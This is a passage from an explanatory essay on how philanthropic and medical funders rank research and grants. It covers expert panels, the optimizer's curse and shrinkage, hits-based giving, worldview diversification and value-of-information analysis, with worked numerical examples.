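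Organisers have tried several remedies. *Prioritising communicable disease research in Afghanistan* (2026) compares the priorities of scorers of Afghan origin with everyone else's, which would show a difference that a single average hides. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* (2024), an exercise coordinated by Song and Rudan, looked for clusters of experts who scored alike and found none, though this check cannot detect a bias that the whole panel shares.

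Another remedy is to give some of the decisions to people outside the field. In *Priority setting for the implementation of effective interventions for cancer prevention* (2026), a Japanese exercise, patients and members of the public helped choose the criteria, and researchers did the scoring. Charity Entrepreneurship also consults people who compare whole fields, such as funders with a range of grantees, because a specialist in fish disease may not know whether disease matters more than the way fish are transported. These generalists have less reason to favour one field but know less about each.

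The pandemic exercise also compared its results with a list from ChatGPT and took the similarities as support for the experts' priorities. This support is weak because ChatGPT was trained on text by such experts and could easily have picked up the same biases. None of these remedies solves the problem of experts declining to take part, and Yoshida and colleagues consider the effect of low response rates unresolved. Charity Entrepreneurship has a more general safeguard, which is to limit how much expert opinion counts. It expected to give expert opinion more than a fifth of the weight in its verdicts, but probably no more than a third.

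## The case for not following the estimates

Score tables, models and expert panels all rank ideas, but some funders don't automatically fund whatever comes first, even when they made the ranking themselves. They treat an estimate as one piece of evidence about an idea and are willing to overrule it. Part of their reason is statistical, because the ideas at the top of a ranking tend to be overestimated.

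### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates the problem with three options that are all truly worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each with a standard error of 1. The estimates are unbiased, as likely to be too low as too high. The analyst then picks the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average, and so tends to overestimate the value of the chosen option even though no single estimate was careless or optimistic.

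The gap between the highest estimate and the true value grows with the number of options. The highest of 100 estimates would be about 2.5 standard errors too high if all the ideas were equally good, by the calculation used earlier for long lists.

The gap narrows when the options really differ, because the best one then often has the highest estimate. But it narrows more slowly than the 2006 paper claimed. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. If the three true values are one standard error apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the winner falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as first reported. If they are two standard errors apart, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, and the average shortfall is 0.21, not 0.05.

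If all the ideas are of the same kind and all the estimates are equally reliable, the idea with the highest estimate is still the best bet, even if its results fall short of the estimate. But the funder will expect too much from it, which matters if they could keep the money or spend it elsewhere. When some estimates are much less reliable than others, the winner's curse can also cause the wrong idea to rank first.

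### Shrinking an estimate

Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each estimate toward what is typical of its kind, and further if the estimate is unreliable. Suppose the true values of a certain kind of idea follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. This is the prior, or what the funder believes before seeing an estimate. The estimate *x* is the idea's true value *v* plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation *e*. By Bayes' rule, the most probable value of *v* is the one that minimises

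(*v* − *m*)² ÷ *s*² + (*x* − *v*)² ÷ *e*²

The first term penalises values far from the typical one, and the second penalises values far from the estimate. Setting the derivative to zero gives (*v* − *m*) ÷ *s*² = (*x* − *v*) ÷ *e*², and solving for *v* gives

*v* = *m* + (*x* − *m*) × *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²)

With normal distributions, the most probable value is also the expected value. The fraction at the end is how much of the gap between the estimate and the typical value the funder should keep. If the error is as large as the spread of true values, the funder should keep half of that gap.

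In this example, the typical value is 0 and the spread is 1:

| | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3 | 1.5 |
| Standard error | 2 | 0.5 |
| Share kept | 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 |
| Adjusted value | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A's estimate is twice B's, but its adjusted value is half of B's. There is still a 27% chance that A is the better idea.

If the prior is correct, shrinkage removes the average disappointment, because the adjusted value equals the average true value of ideas with that estimate. Smith and Winkler's remedy uses hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as does a paper from the following year, which its co-author recalls in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). This method uses the estimates themselves to help set the prior. For example, if the estimates for 100 ideas have a variance of 5 and their errors have a variance of 4, the true values have a variance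 of about 1. The method works well with many comparable ideas and errors of known size, but a funder choosing between a vaccine trial and a tax campaign has neither.

### Why Karnofsky would not take estimates literally

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011), Holden Karnofsky used this model to argue against filling a formula with rough guesses and giving to whichever charity scores highest. He compared donors who do this to someone choosing between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second average more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula would give the restaurants adjusted ratings of 3.97 and 4.70.

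Many donors try to be cautious by cutting a rough estimate by a fixed percentage. Karnofsky used a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging to show why this can fail. A stranger threatens to use magic to cause enormous harm unless you give them a few dollars. Even if you cut the estimated harm by 99.99% because you are that sure the threat is empty, the stranger can name a harm so large that paying still seems worthwhile.

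Karnofsky's model instead discounts claims more heavily the larger they are. If paying supposedly does *X* units of good, but the true figure could easily be 0 or 2*X*, the estimate's error is about *X*. If such actions typically do 0 units of good, with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate shrinks to *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 units is then worth about 0.1 units, and a claim of a million is worth about a millionth of a unit. With a flat 99.99% discount, the second claim would be worth 100 units.

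Karnofsky did not want funders to run this formula on every grant. They would first have to decide whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities, and nobody knew the average for any of these groups. He thought his intuition drew on far more information than he could write down. He admitted that trusting it could be an excuse for believing what he wanted, but he preferred stating an intuition openly to using a formula that left out most of that information.

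He advised demanding more evidence for larger commitments and giving extra weight to conclusions that several unrelated analyses support. The formula shows why the second rule makes sense. If four independent estimates of idea A average 3, each with a standard error of 2, their average has a standard error of 1. A's adjusted value then rises from 0.6 to 1.5, which puts it ahead of B.

Karnofsky also worried that if donors ignore how reliable an estimate is, a charity has no reason to publish details that might lower the estimate.

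### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (Karnofsky, 2014) broadened the argument. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the world, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the conclusion. In cluster thinking, the person considers the decision from several perspectives and weights each perspective's conclusion by its reliability. An explicit model can be one of these perspectives, but an unreliable model gets little weight, however large its estimate.

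Karnofsky's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates how many lives each would save per dollar, then discounts each estimate for weak evidence and other doubts. These discounts leave a quarter of the vaccination estimate and only 1/8,000 of the space estimate. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccination charity's, which is easy to reach by counting everyone who might one day live on other planets.

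The cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses vaccination. The calculation favours the space charity, but it is so uncertain that it gets little weight. Expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour vaccination, and the cluster thinker trusts these more. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as good.

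One reason to limit a model's influence is that a single bad step can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) to be worth buying, and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. If only one of these estimates is wrong, and the true probability is 1 in 100,000, the combined probability is at least 50,000 times too high. Karnofsky also expects that nobody will have listed most of a donation's effects, but he thinks expert opinion and ordinary moral rules often predict whether those effects will be good or bad.

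His other evidence comes from forecasting, where successful systems usually combine several models and don't let the most extreme one dominate. This is weaker evidence for cluster thinking in philanthropy, because funders may never learn which models work, as election forecasters soon do.

Karnofsky still considered sequence thinking better than cluster thinking for generating ideas and understanding a subject, and thought the world needed more of it. He had at first dismissed several important ideas as naive chains of logic, including the argument that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones. He therefore used sequence thinking to investigate and cluster thinking to make most final choices.

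If an enormous estimate is correct, cluster thinking leads to rejecting the best option, as does adding scores in a weighted factor model. Cluster thinking is also hard for others to check, since the weights are often in the decision-maker's head. Karnofsky acknowledged that a cluster thinker may be unable to explain a decision fully, and may give one unconvincing reason instead of many.

### Hits-based giving

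In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) was willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail, if success would do enough good. It would value a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. This approach is very different from favouring safe, well-tested programmes, which would seem to follow from distrust of speculative estimates.

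A funder with this policy needs to make many grants. If each grant has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 35% with ten grants but only 0.5% with 50. Karnofsky compared this to venture capital, where a few investments earn most of the profit. He pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and preventing mass starvation, and to Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill.

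Karnofsky then asked which common rules would have stopped a funder from backing projects like these. He concluded that a hits-based funder should not insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement, and should not avoid controversy. It should also be willing to make grants it cannot fully justify in writing, since a case that is easy to explain has probably already attracted other funders.

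Instead of following these rules, the funder looks for important and neglected problems, considers a grant's best and worst plausible results, and relies on people who know the field deeply. This approach depends heavily on personal trust. Karnofsky shared a house with people who had similar interests, and he did not want to exclude friends from advising him or seeking grants. He proposed disclosing such connections and looking hard for opposing views, but accepted that some risk of bias would remain.

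The historical examples show that large successes happen, but not how often. Karnofsky acknowledged possible survivorship bias, although he thought there were too few comparable philanthropists for it to explain the pattern entirely. The strategy is excellent if one in ten such grants succeeds, but it may be worse than buying mosquito nets if only one in 10,000 does.

Hits-based giving contradicts the 2011 argument less directly than it may seem to, because shrinkage corrects for errors in an estimate, and hits-based giving means accepting risk in the outcome. A grant with a known 10% chance of success needs no shrinkage. But the 10% is nearly always a guess, and a funder who picks the most exciting proposals will tend to pick those where the guess is too high.

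*Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of Coefficient Giving's policy, makes a similar concession. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and sees this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants, even when a riskier one has a higher estimate. It now expects some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as predicted and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. It refuses to fund a project if it can't tell what success would look like.

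Its successes include early support for using machine learning in protein design at the laboratory of David Baker, who later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins. It also funded campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. But its funding for gene drives, which spread genetic changes through wild mosquitoes, has advanced the science without yet saving lives. After COVID-19, its grantees argued for government spending on pandemic preparedness, but most of that spending never came.

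### Spreading money across worldviews

Some disagreements would remain even if every estimate were accurate, because they concern what to count. Suppose a campaign helps 200 hens for the same price as helping one person by the same amount. A funder who thinks there is a 10% chance that a hen matters 10% as much as a person, and otherwise not at all, will count each hen as 0.01 of a person. The 200 hens then count as two people, so the funder will choose the campaign. If both figures were 5%, the hens would count as half a person and the funder would help the person instead. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* describes such numbers as fairly arbitrary. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funding partner, guesses that following them would lead it to support one cause and ignore all the others.

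Coefficient Giving instead divides money among several "worldviews", or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four, which respectively prioritise measurable improvements in human health and income, the prevention of global catastrophes, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. Each worldview's share depends on how credible the funder finds it overall. Coefficient Giving explained in 2016 that the shares need not be equal.

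Coefficient Giving's main argument for spreading its money is that there may be no common scale on which to compare different moral views. For example, giving hens a low weight doesn't fully capture the view that human suffering is bad in a distinctive way. Coefficient Giving concedes that its position is controversial in philosophy, and that spreading its money means it won't maximise impact by any single standard.

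Even if worldviews can be compared on a common scale, a large funder also has practical reasons to support several. Each worldview has a limited number of excellent opportunities, so a large funder that backs only one worldview will eventually pay for mediocre projects while better ones elsewhere go unfunded. This matters much less to a small donor, who will not exhaust the best opportunities. Working in several areas also makes it easier to change course, because the funder already has staff and contacts in each.

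The alternative to worldview diversification is to multiply what is at stake under each moral view by the probability that the view is correct, then choose the option with the highest total. A view with a 1% probability and stakes a million times higher than its rivals would then decide where all the money went, whereas under worldview diversification it might get about 1% of the money. *The train to crazy town* suggests that maximising this way may suit an ideal agent but is too risky for real people.

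Worldview diversification can also waste money by the funder's own standards. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* argues that a funder should estimate the relative value of projects in different areas and try to equalise marginal returns across areas and years. The following invented figures show what can go wrong otherwise:

| What the last $1,000 buys | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
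| Healthy years for people | 20 | 20 |
| Years out of cages for hens | 2,000 | 8,000 |

If the funder moves $1,000 from hens to people in year 1 and does the reverse in year 2, people gain 20 healthy years and then lose 20, while hens gain 6,000 years out of cages overall. The funder can tell that this is better without deciding how much a hen matters. So even a funder that refuses to put all its values on one scale needs to compare its budgets over time.

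### How Coefficient Giving chooses now

Within global health and wellbeing, Coefficient Giving does use a common scale. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and values a year of healthy life at 100,000 units. A grant must usually be expected to produce at least 2,000 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for every $50. A near-certain return of 3,000 units per dollar would meet this threshold, as would a 10% chance of 30,000.

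One grant went to a team developing a cheap scanner to detect lead in paint. For the project to have much effect, official bodies had to validate the scanner, regulators in badly affected countries had to use it, and this had to reduce the lead in paint. Coefficient Giving estimated the probability of each step and concluded that the $350,000 grant would save about 23,000 years of healthy life on average. That is about 6,500 units per dollar, so the grant would still meet the minimum if the estimate were three times too high, but not four times.

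The funder calls such models "only tools to aid in decision-making". It also considers the people running a project and expert advice, and may skip the model for grants that are very small or hard to quantify. Senior leaders formally approve grants but often defer to the staff who know the field best. Those staff record their forecasts and later check them.

Ranking existing proposals leaves out opportunities that a funder could help create, a limit Alexander Berger describes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Coefficient Giving, which directed over $1 billion in 2025, has traditionally tried to make the last dollar in each area do about the same amount of good. But many of its best grants went to organisations that existed only because its staff had recruited a founder or helped to start them. Berger therefore wants staff to spend more time creating opportunities,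 even though this leaves less time for comparing available grants.

Berger also cites a $250,000 grant made in 2019 to a student side project that trained people for careers in AI safety. The project's first cohort had five fellows, and it now runs several cohorts a year with around 100 fellows each. Berger picked this example in hindsight, so it can't show how often grants like this succeed.

The funder still spends heavily on programmes with strong evidence. Together with Good Ventures, it has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

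### Replies in defence of the estimates

Shrinkage is itself a calculation, so it is an odd argument against calculating. Toby Ord made this point in a comment on the 2011 post. He agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates, but thought Karnofsky had confused the goal of maximising expected value with a poor way of calculating it. In the example with ideas A and B, the funder who picks B is following the corrected estimates.

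Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, replied that the objection was more fundamental. In his view, expected value may be the right goal but the wrong level of detail to reason at, much like trying to explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. Nobody can calculate how much good promoting the rule of law in a country does, but people can still judge that it is very valuable.

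Another commenter, Jonah S., replied that intuition often misses tenfold differences, which may account for most of the gap between good and excellent projects. Sempere's experiment gives this some support, since his researchers agreed much more about the order of the works than about the ratios between them.

Choosing by intuition is also subject to the optimizer's curse. Christian Smith points out in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that informal comparisons, too, involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option. A grant officer who reads 50 proposals and funds the most impressive one has probably picked a proposal that looked better than it was. The officer may never notice, because there is no written estimate to compare with the result. This is a strong reason for funders to write estimates down, even if they intend to overrule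 some of them.

A stronger reply to Karnofsky is that the adjustment depends on a prior that people can reasonably dispute. In the earlier example, B ranks above A if the typical idea is worth 0 and the spread is 1. If the typical idea is worth more than 1, or the spread is more than about 1.9, A ranks first again. When BeerAdvocate reduced the number of imaginary reviews it added, lesser-known beers overtook many of the mainstream ones at the top of its list.

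David Barry, commenting on GiveWell's post, showed how much this could matter for charities. He took a published estimate of $100 per life saved, assumed the charity was at the threshold of the most cost-effective 5%, and worked out what a typical charity would cost. The answer was $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, and $260 if they differed by a factor of ten. He later noted that he had not allowed for errors in the $100 figure itself.

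The shape of the prior matters as well as its spread. Ord objected that a normal or lognormal distribution was the wrong choice for cases like Pascal's mugging. Under a normal distribution, extreme values are so rare that an extreme estimate is almost certainly a mistake. If the prior has heavy tails, meaning that a few ideas are far better than the rest, a high estimate deserves more trust.

Suppose an estimate of 10 has a standard error of 2. If ideas have a typical value of 0 and a spread of 1, the estimate shrinks to 2. If one idea in 100 instead comes from a group with a spread of 10, the estimate shrinks only to about 9.4, because the idea almost certainly belongs to that group. An estimate of 3 would still shrink to about 0.6.

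Errors can have heavy tails too. If one estimate in 100 also has an error ten times as large as usual, the estimate of 10 shrinks to about 5.5. Large errors do occur. The deworming figure in DCP2, for example, was about a hundred times too favourable. How far a funder should trust a very high estimate therefore depends on how common exceptionally good ideas are relative to very large errors. This probably differs between fields, and a funder can learn something about it by checking how much past estimates changed when they were re-examined.

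Smith rejects the Bayesian remedy for a more basic reason. He thinks it is a mistake to represent deep uncertainty by a single probability, and he criticises both Karnofsky's version and the one in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* for doing so. Karnofsky had raised a similar worry in 2014. A person may give a 50% chance both to a coin landing heads and to a charity failing for some unforeseen reason, but the first figure rests on a well-understood process and the second on very little. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should be more hesitant to act on the second kind of figure.

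A defender of single probabilities can reply that a funder who has to decide today must still act as if the charity's chance of failure were some number. But the difference between the charity's 50% and the coin's matters when the funder can wait or is choosing among many options. A week of research could move the charity's 50% to 20% or 80%, but wouldn't change the coin's. If the funder picks the most promising of 100 charities, its estimated chance of failure is probably too low, an error that doesn't arise when picking one of 100 fair coins.

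A more elaborate model can represent this by giving the probability itself a range. Smith's objection applies to the range too, because someone has to choose it, and for a new kind of project there may be no record of similar cases to base it on. The formula will still produce a precise answer, but the funder has no good reason to trust that answer more than the original guess.

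## How to value research before its result is known

A funder who does not trust an estimate can sometimes pay for research to improve it. But research is harder to rank than delivering an intervention, because its benefit depends on what the researchers find, whether the findings change anyone's decisions, and how soon someone else would have found the same thing.

The right method depends on the kind of research. If a study compares options that already exist, such as two cancer drugs, a funder can estimate how much the result would improve the choice between them. If researchers are looking for something that may not exist, such as an economical fusion reactor, the funder has to estimate the chance that extra work will find it.

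### What perfect information is worth

Suppose a funder has $10 million and two options. Option A yields 10 units of good per dollar. Option B yields 30 units per dollar with probability 0.2 and 2 units otherwise, so its expected value is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6 units per dollar. With no further information, the funder should choose A, which yields 100 million units.

Now suppose a study would reveal B's true yield. One time in five, the funder would learn that B yields 30 and switch to it; otherwise, the funder would stay with A. The average is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 units per dollar, or 4 more than before. This gain, 40 million units over the whole budget, is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI).

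If the study costs *c* million dollars and the money comes from the same budget, the funder has 10 − *c* million left to spend at an average of 14 units per dollar. The study breaks even when 14 × (10 − *c*) = 100, so the funder should pay no more than about $2.86 million, even for a study that is certain to be right.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. A study that costs *c* out of a budget of *m*, and has probability *p* of revealing an option *n* times as good as the best known one, is worth funding if

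*p* × (*n* − 1) > *c* ÷ (*m* − *c*)

Information is worth more when it guides more spending or the same decision repeatedly. A funder with $1 billion should pay for a $10 million study that has just over a 1% chance of finding something twice as good as its current best option, while a funder with $20 million would need a 100% chance. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* illustrates the value of repeated use with tasting the coffee at five shops, which makes sense near an office but not on a weekend visit to another city.

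Medical researchers usually have more than two options and many uncertain quantities. Andronis, Billingham and colleagues (2016), in *A practical application of value of information and prospective payback of research*, give the general formula:

EVPI = E[max NB(*j*, *θ*)] − max E[NB(*j*, *θ*)]

Here *j* is the treatment, *θ* is the set of uncertain quantities, E is the average over *θ*, and max selects the treatment with the highest value. NB is net benefit, the monetary value of the health gained minus the cost. A modeller can calculate both terms from a single Monte Carlo simulation. For the first term, the modeller takes the net benefit of the best treatment in each simulated world and averages these values. For the second, the modeller averages each treatment's net benefit over all the worlds and takes the highest average.

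Andronis and colleagues call EVPI a "first hurdle", because a study can't be a good investment if it costs more than perfect information would be worth. Researchers can also calculate the value of knowing a single input exactly, which helps them decide what a study should measure.

### Imperfect studies

Real studies can give the wrong answer. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from deciding after a study of a particular size and design rather than without one. In the table, the funder can buy a study that classifies B correctly a given share of the time, whichever kind B is.

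| Study of option B | Chance the funder switches to B | Average units per dollar | Most the funder should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | 0% | 10.0 | $0 |
| Right 80% of the time | 32% | 11.9 | $1.61 million |
| Right 90% of the time | 26% | 13.0 | $2.28 million |
| Always right | 20% | 14.0 | $2.86 million |

The study that is right 60% of the time contains some information. A favourable result raises the chance that B is the good kind from 20% to 27%, and raises B's expected yield from 7.6 to 9.6. But that is still below 10, so the funder would choose A whatever the study found, and should pay nothing for it.

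A larger trial is more accurate but costs more and takes longer. Subtracting the trial's cost from its EVSI gives the expected net benefit of sampling, and the best trial size is the one that maximises it. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* compares possible sizes for a follow-on trial of allergy assessment. The best size was 840 participants, which would cost £1.85 million and have a net value of £241.7 million, compared with £2.37 million and £241.5 million for a trial with 1,267 participants. The choice of what to measure mattered far more than the number of participants. If the larger trial recorded only clinical outcomes, and not costs or quality of life, its net value would be £17.2 million.

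The number of patients also depends on when the results arrive. For a proposed British lung cancer trial, Andronis and colleagues expected 19,150 patients over five years to face the choice between the two treatments. Because the results would take seven years, discounting at 3.5% a year reduced this to the equivalent of about 13,800.

### Ranking cancer trials

Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, has worked since the 1990s on using these measures to set research priorities. In *A pilot study of value of information analysis to support research recommendations* (2004), Claxton, Eggington and colleagues calculated EVPI for six topics that NICE had recently appraised. It ranged from £2.8 million for a method of preparing cell samples to £865 million for two drugs that prevent further strokes. They concluded that more research on the cell sample method should not be a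 priority. They also found which treatments were worth including in a new stroke trial.

These analyses are cheap compared with a clinical trial, but too slow for the first screening of a long list. Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues estimated that each topic took about six weeks of a researcher's time in a similar pilot for the health service's research programme (*A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, 2004). Meltzer, Hoomans and colleagues set out versions that need less modelling, to make the method more practical (*Minimal modeling approaches to value of information analysis for health research*, 2011).

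*Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) used a simple model of this kind to value nine proposals at SWOG, an American network that runs cancer trials. The model simulated each trial's possible results and compared the treatment decisions that would follow with those doctors would make on existing evidence. It then multiplied the difference in health and costs by the number of patients who would face the decision over ten years. SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5 before and after seeing the estimates.

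| Proposed trial | Estimated value ($ billion) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown origin | 16.4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Breast, 276 patients | 2.4 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreatic | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast, 60 patients | −0.03 | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast, 1,000 patients | −0.07 | 2.50 | 2.56 |
| Gastric | −1.1 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Colorectal, 86 patients | −1.1 | 2.22 | 2.50 |
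| Colorectal, 102 patients | −2.1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Eight of the nine scores changed. The bladder trial rose from joint fifth to joint first, and the gastric trial fell from joint second to seventh. But the proposal with by far the highest estimated value kept its poor score, and the committee changed none of its decisions to approve or reject. By the method's own logic, the information was therefore worth nothing, although the new ranking could have mattered if SWOG could have afforded only a few of the trials.

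The negative values arose mainly because many of the trials tested very expensive drugs. At $150,000 per QALY, a common American threshold, the expected health gains were worth less than the extra spending on treatment. A funder who is free to ignore a result can lose only the cost of the study, so the trial itself does harm in this way only if doctors are likely to adopt the drug after a good result even when it is poor value.

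Some investigators thought it unfair to penalise a trial for a drug price they could not control. Others objected that the method favoured common cancers. In response, Carlson and colleagues added one version that left out treatment costs and another that calculated value per patient. But a funder trying to do the most good with a fixed budget needs to count the full cost and all the patients.

The inputs were also weak, because the clinicians found it hard to say how uncertain they were about a treatment. The researchers used a wider survey or SWOG's past success rate instead. After the pilot, 42% of the committee members who responded supported adding such estimates to their reviews, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed.

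### Information that nobody uses

The usual formulas assume that the decision-maker follows the evidence. If a funder's board would choose option A whatever a study found, even a perfect study would be worth nothing to it. In medicine, thousands of doctors make the decision, and they may not read the trial or may prefer the treatment they know. Minelli and Baio (2015) point out in *Value of Information* that more research does not help when doctors already have good evidence and fail to use it. The money would do more good if spent on changing what they do.

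A rival method, prospective payback, is meant to include this step. The modeller describes a favourable, an inconclusive and an unfavourable result, then asks experts how each would change the share of patients who get each treatment. The trial's value is the difference between what would happen after each result and what would happen without the trial, averaged over the possible results. Andronis and colleagues applied both methods to two proposed cancer trials. Both trials were good investments under either method, but the estimates of their value differed, largely because the methods used different assumptions about what doctors would do with the results.

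Payback is simpler to calculate, but it requires guessing how doctors will react to a result nobody has seen yet. Fleurence applied it to four trials in *Setting priorities for research* (2007). Two looked cost-effective, but the answer for the other two depended on the assumed chances of a positive, negative or inconclusive result. She also concluded that researchers needed to study further how findings reach practice.

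A funder that will act on the answer itself avoids much of this problem. In 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, worth about $39 million in total, specifically to improve its later funding decisions, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26* (2026). Brown, in *How does research affect philanthropy?*, shows how GiveWell would estimate the value of a $2 million trial:

- There is a 30% chance that the trial will improve GiveWell's view of a programme.
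- If it does, GiveWell will move $10 million a year to the programme for ten years.
- That money will do 11 times as much good as cash transfers, instead of 10 times.

Each year of better spending is worth an extra $10 million in cash transfers, or $3 million after allowing for the 30% chance. Over ten years, with later years discounted, this comes to about $24 million. Dividing by the trial's cost gives 12 times the value of cash, slightly better than the programme the trial would test.

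This result depends on the gap between 10 and 11, which is much smaller than the likely error in either number. If the programme turned out to be 10.5 times as good as cash, the trial would be worth only six times as much as cash. The calculation is more convincing when a study could reveal a large difference.

Two past trials that GiveWell funded had large effects on its spending. It spent $4 million on a trial of New Incentives, a charity that pays Nigerian families to vaccinate their children. The effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times GiveWell's previous best guess, and GiveWell later granted the programme more than $100 million. It also contributed $250,000 to a trial of No Lean Season, which encouraged people to migrate for seasonal work. Earlier trials had found increases in migration of 22 to 40 percentage points, but the new one found no effect in 2017 and an increase of 12 points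 in 2018. The programme's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved, and GiveWell avoided spending about $5 million a year on it. Brown chose these cases to show that research can matter, so we can't tell from them how often a study leaves GiveWell's plans unchanged.

Research can also be valuable because it changes what other funders do. *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* finds that such research can sometimes be a better use of money than giving directly to highly effective programmes, even if the influence lasts a year or less. For example, if research persuades a funder to move $100 million from programmes that yield 1 unit per dollar to programmes that yield 3, the gain is 200 million units, five times the gain from perfect information in the $10 million example. It is hard to know whether the research persuaded the funder, who may have been about to move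 the money anyway.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Value-of-information analysis is less useful when nobody can describe the options yet. Fusion researchers, for example, have no working reactors to compare, and nobody knows what the first one would cost to develop, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model for such problems in 2014. Each problem has a difficulty, *D*, which is the amount of money or work needed to solve it. Spending achieves nothing until the total reaches *D*, at which point the problem is completely solved.

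Nobody knows *D*, so the funder has to assign probabilities to its possible values. Cotton-Barratt spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which makes every tenfold range equally likely. Suppose that before anyone worked on a problem, its difficulty could have been anything from $10 million to $1 trillion. Each of the five tenfold ranges then had a 20% chance of containing *D*. Researchers have since spent $10 billion without success, which rules out the lowest three ranges. The other two, $10 billion to $100 billion and $100 billion to $1 trillion, now have a 50% chance each.

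If researchers have already spent *z* and the highest plausible difficulty is *y*, the chance that an extra sum *d* solves the problem is the share of the remaining logarithmic range that it covers:

(ln(*z* + *d*) − ln *z*) ÷ (ln *y* − ln *z*) = ln(1 + *d*/*z*) ÷ ln(*y*/*z*)

When *d* is much smaller than *z*, ln(1 + *d*/*z*) is almost equal to *d*/*z*. The chance of success is then approximately

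*d* ÷ (*z* ln(*y*/*z*))

If *z* is $10 billion and *y* is $1 trillion, ln(*y*/*z*) is ln 100, or about 4.6. The next $10 million is a thousandth of what researchers have already spent, so its chance of success is 0.001 ÷ 4.6, or about 0.02%. A funder who thinks the problem may be impossible should multiply this figure by the probability that a solution exists below the ceiling.

The formula is useful because the ceiling, the hardest number to guess, has the least effect on the result. Raising it a hundredfold, to $100 trillion, only halves the chance of success. Past spending, which determines how neglected the problem is, matters much more. If researchers had spent $1 billion instead of $10 billion, with the ceiling still at $1 trillion, the next $10 million would have about a 0.14% chance of success, nearly seven times as high.

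### Is the logarithmic scale right?

The answer depends on the assumption of a logarithmic scale. If the funder instead spread the probability evenly over dollars between $10 billion and $1 trillion, the next $10 million would have a 0.001% chance of success, about a twentieth of the earlier figure. The main reason to prefer the logarithmic scale is that an even spread over dollars puts 91% of the probability above $100 billion, which is a strong claim for someone who says they don't know how hard the problem is.

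Cotton-Barratt recommends the model only when a funder knows very little about how difficult a problem is. Roughly, this means that before work starts, no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30% chance of containing the true value. A funder who knows more should use that knowledge. For example, if any solution must include a $20 billion test facility, spending less than that has no chance of solving the problem, and much of the probability lies just above $20 billion. If a slow but reliable method would certainly work for $100 billion, a large share of the probability belongs at that figure.

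A Pareto distribution, which has no ceiling, gives a similar formula. The next dollar's chance of success is *α*/*z*, where a smaller *α* makes very hard problems more likely. Setting *α* to 0.22 gives the next dollar the same chance as in the example, but the chance that $1 trillion will be enough falls from 100% to 63%. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people would find it easier to guess a ceiling than a value for *α*.

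Another $100 for fusion has practically no chance of producing a reactor today, since researchers can see they are not close. Cotton-Barratt accepts this but doesn't think it is a serious objection, because the $100 still reduces the amount someone has to spend later.

### Bringing a solution forward

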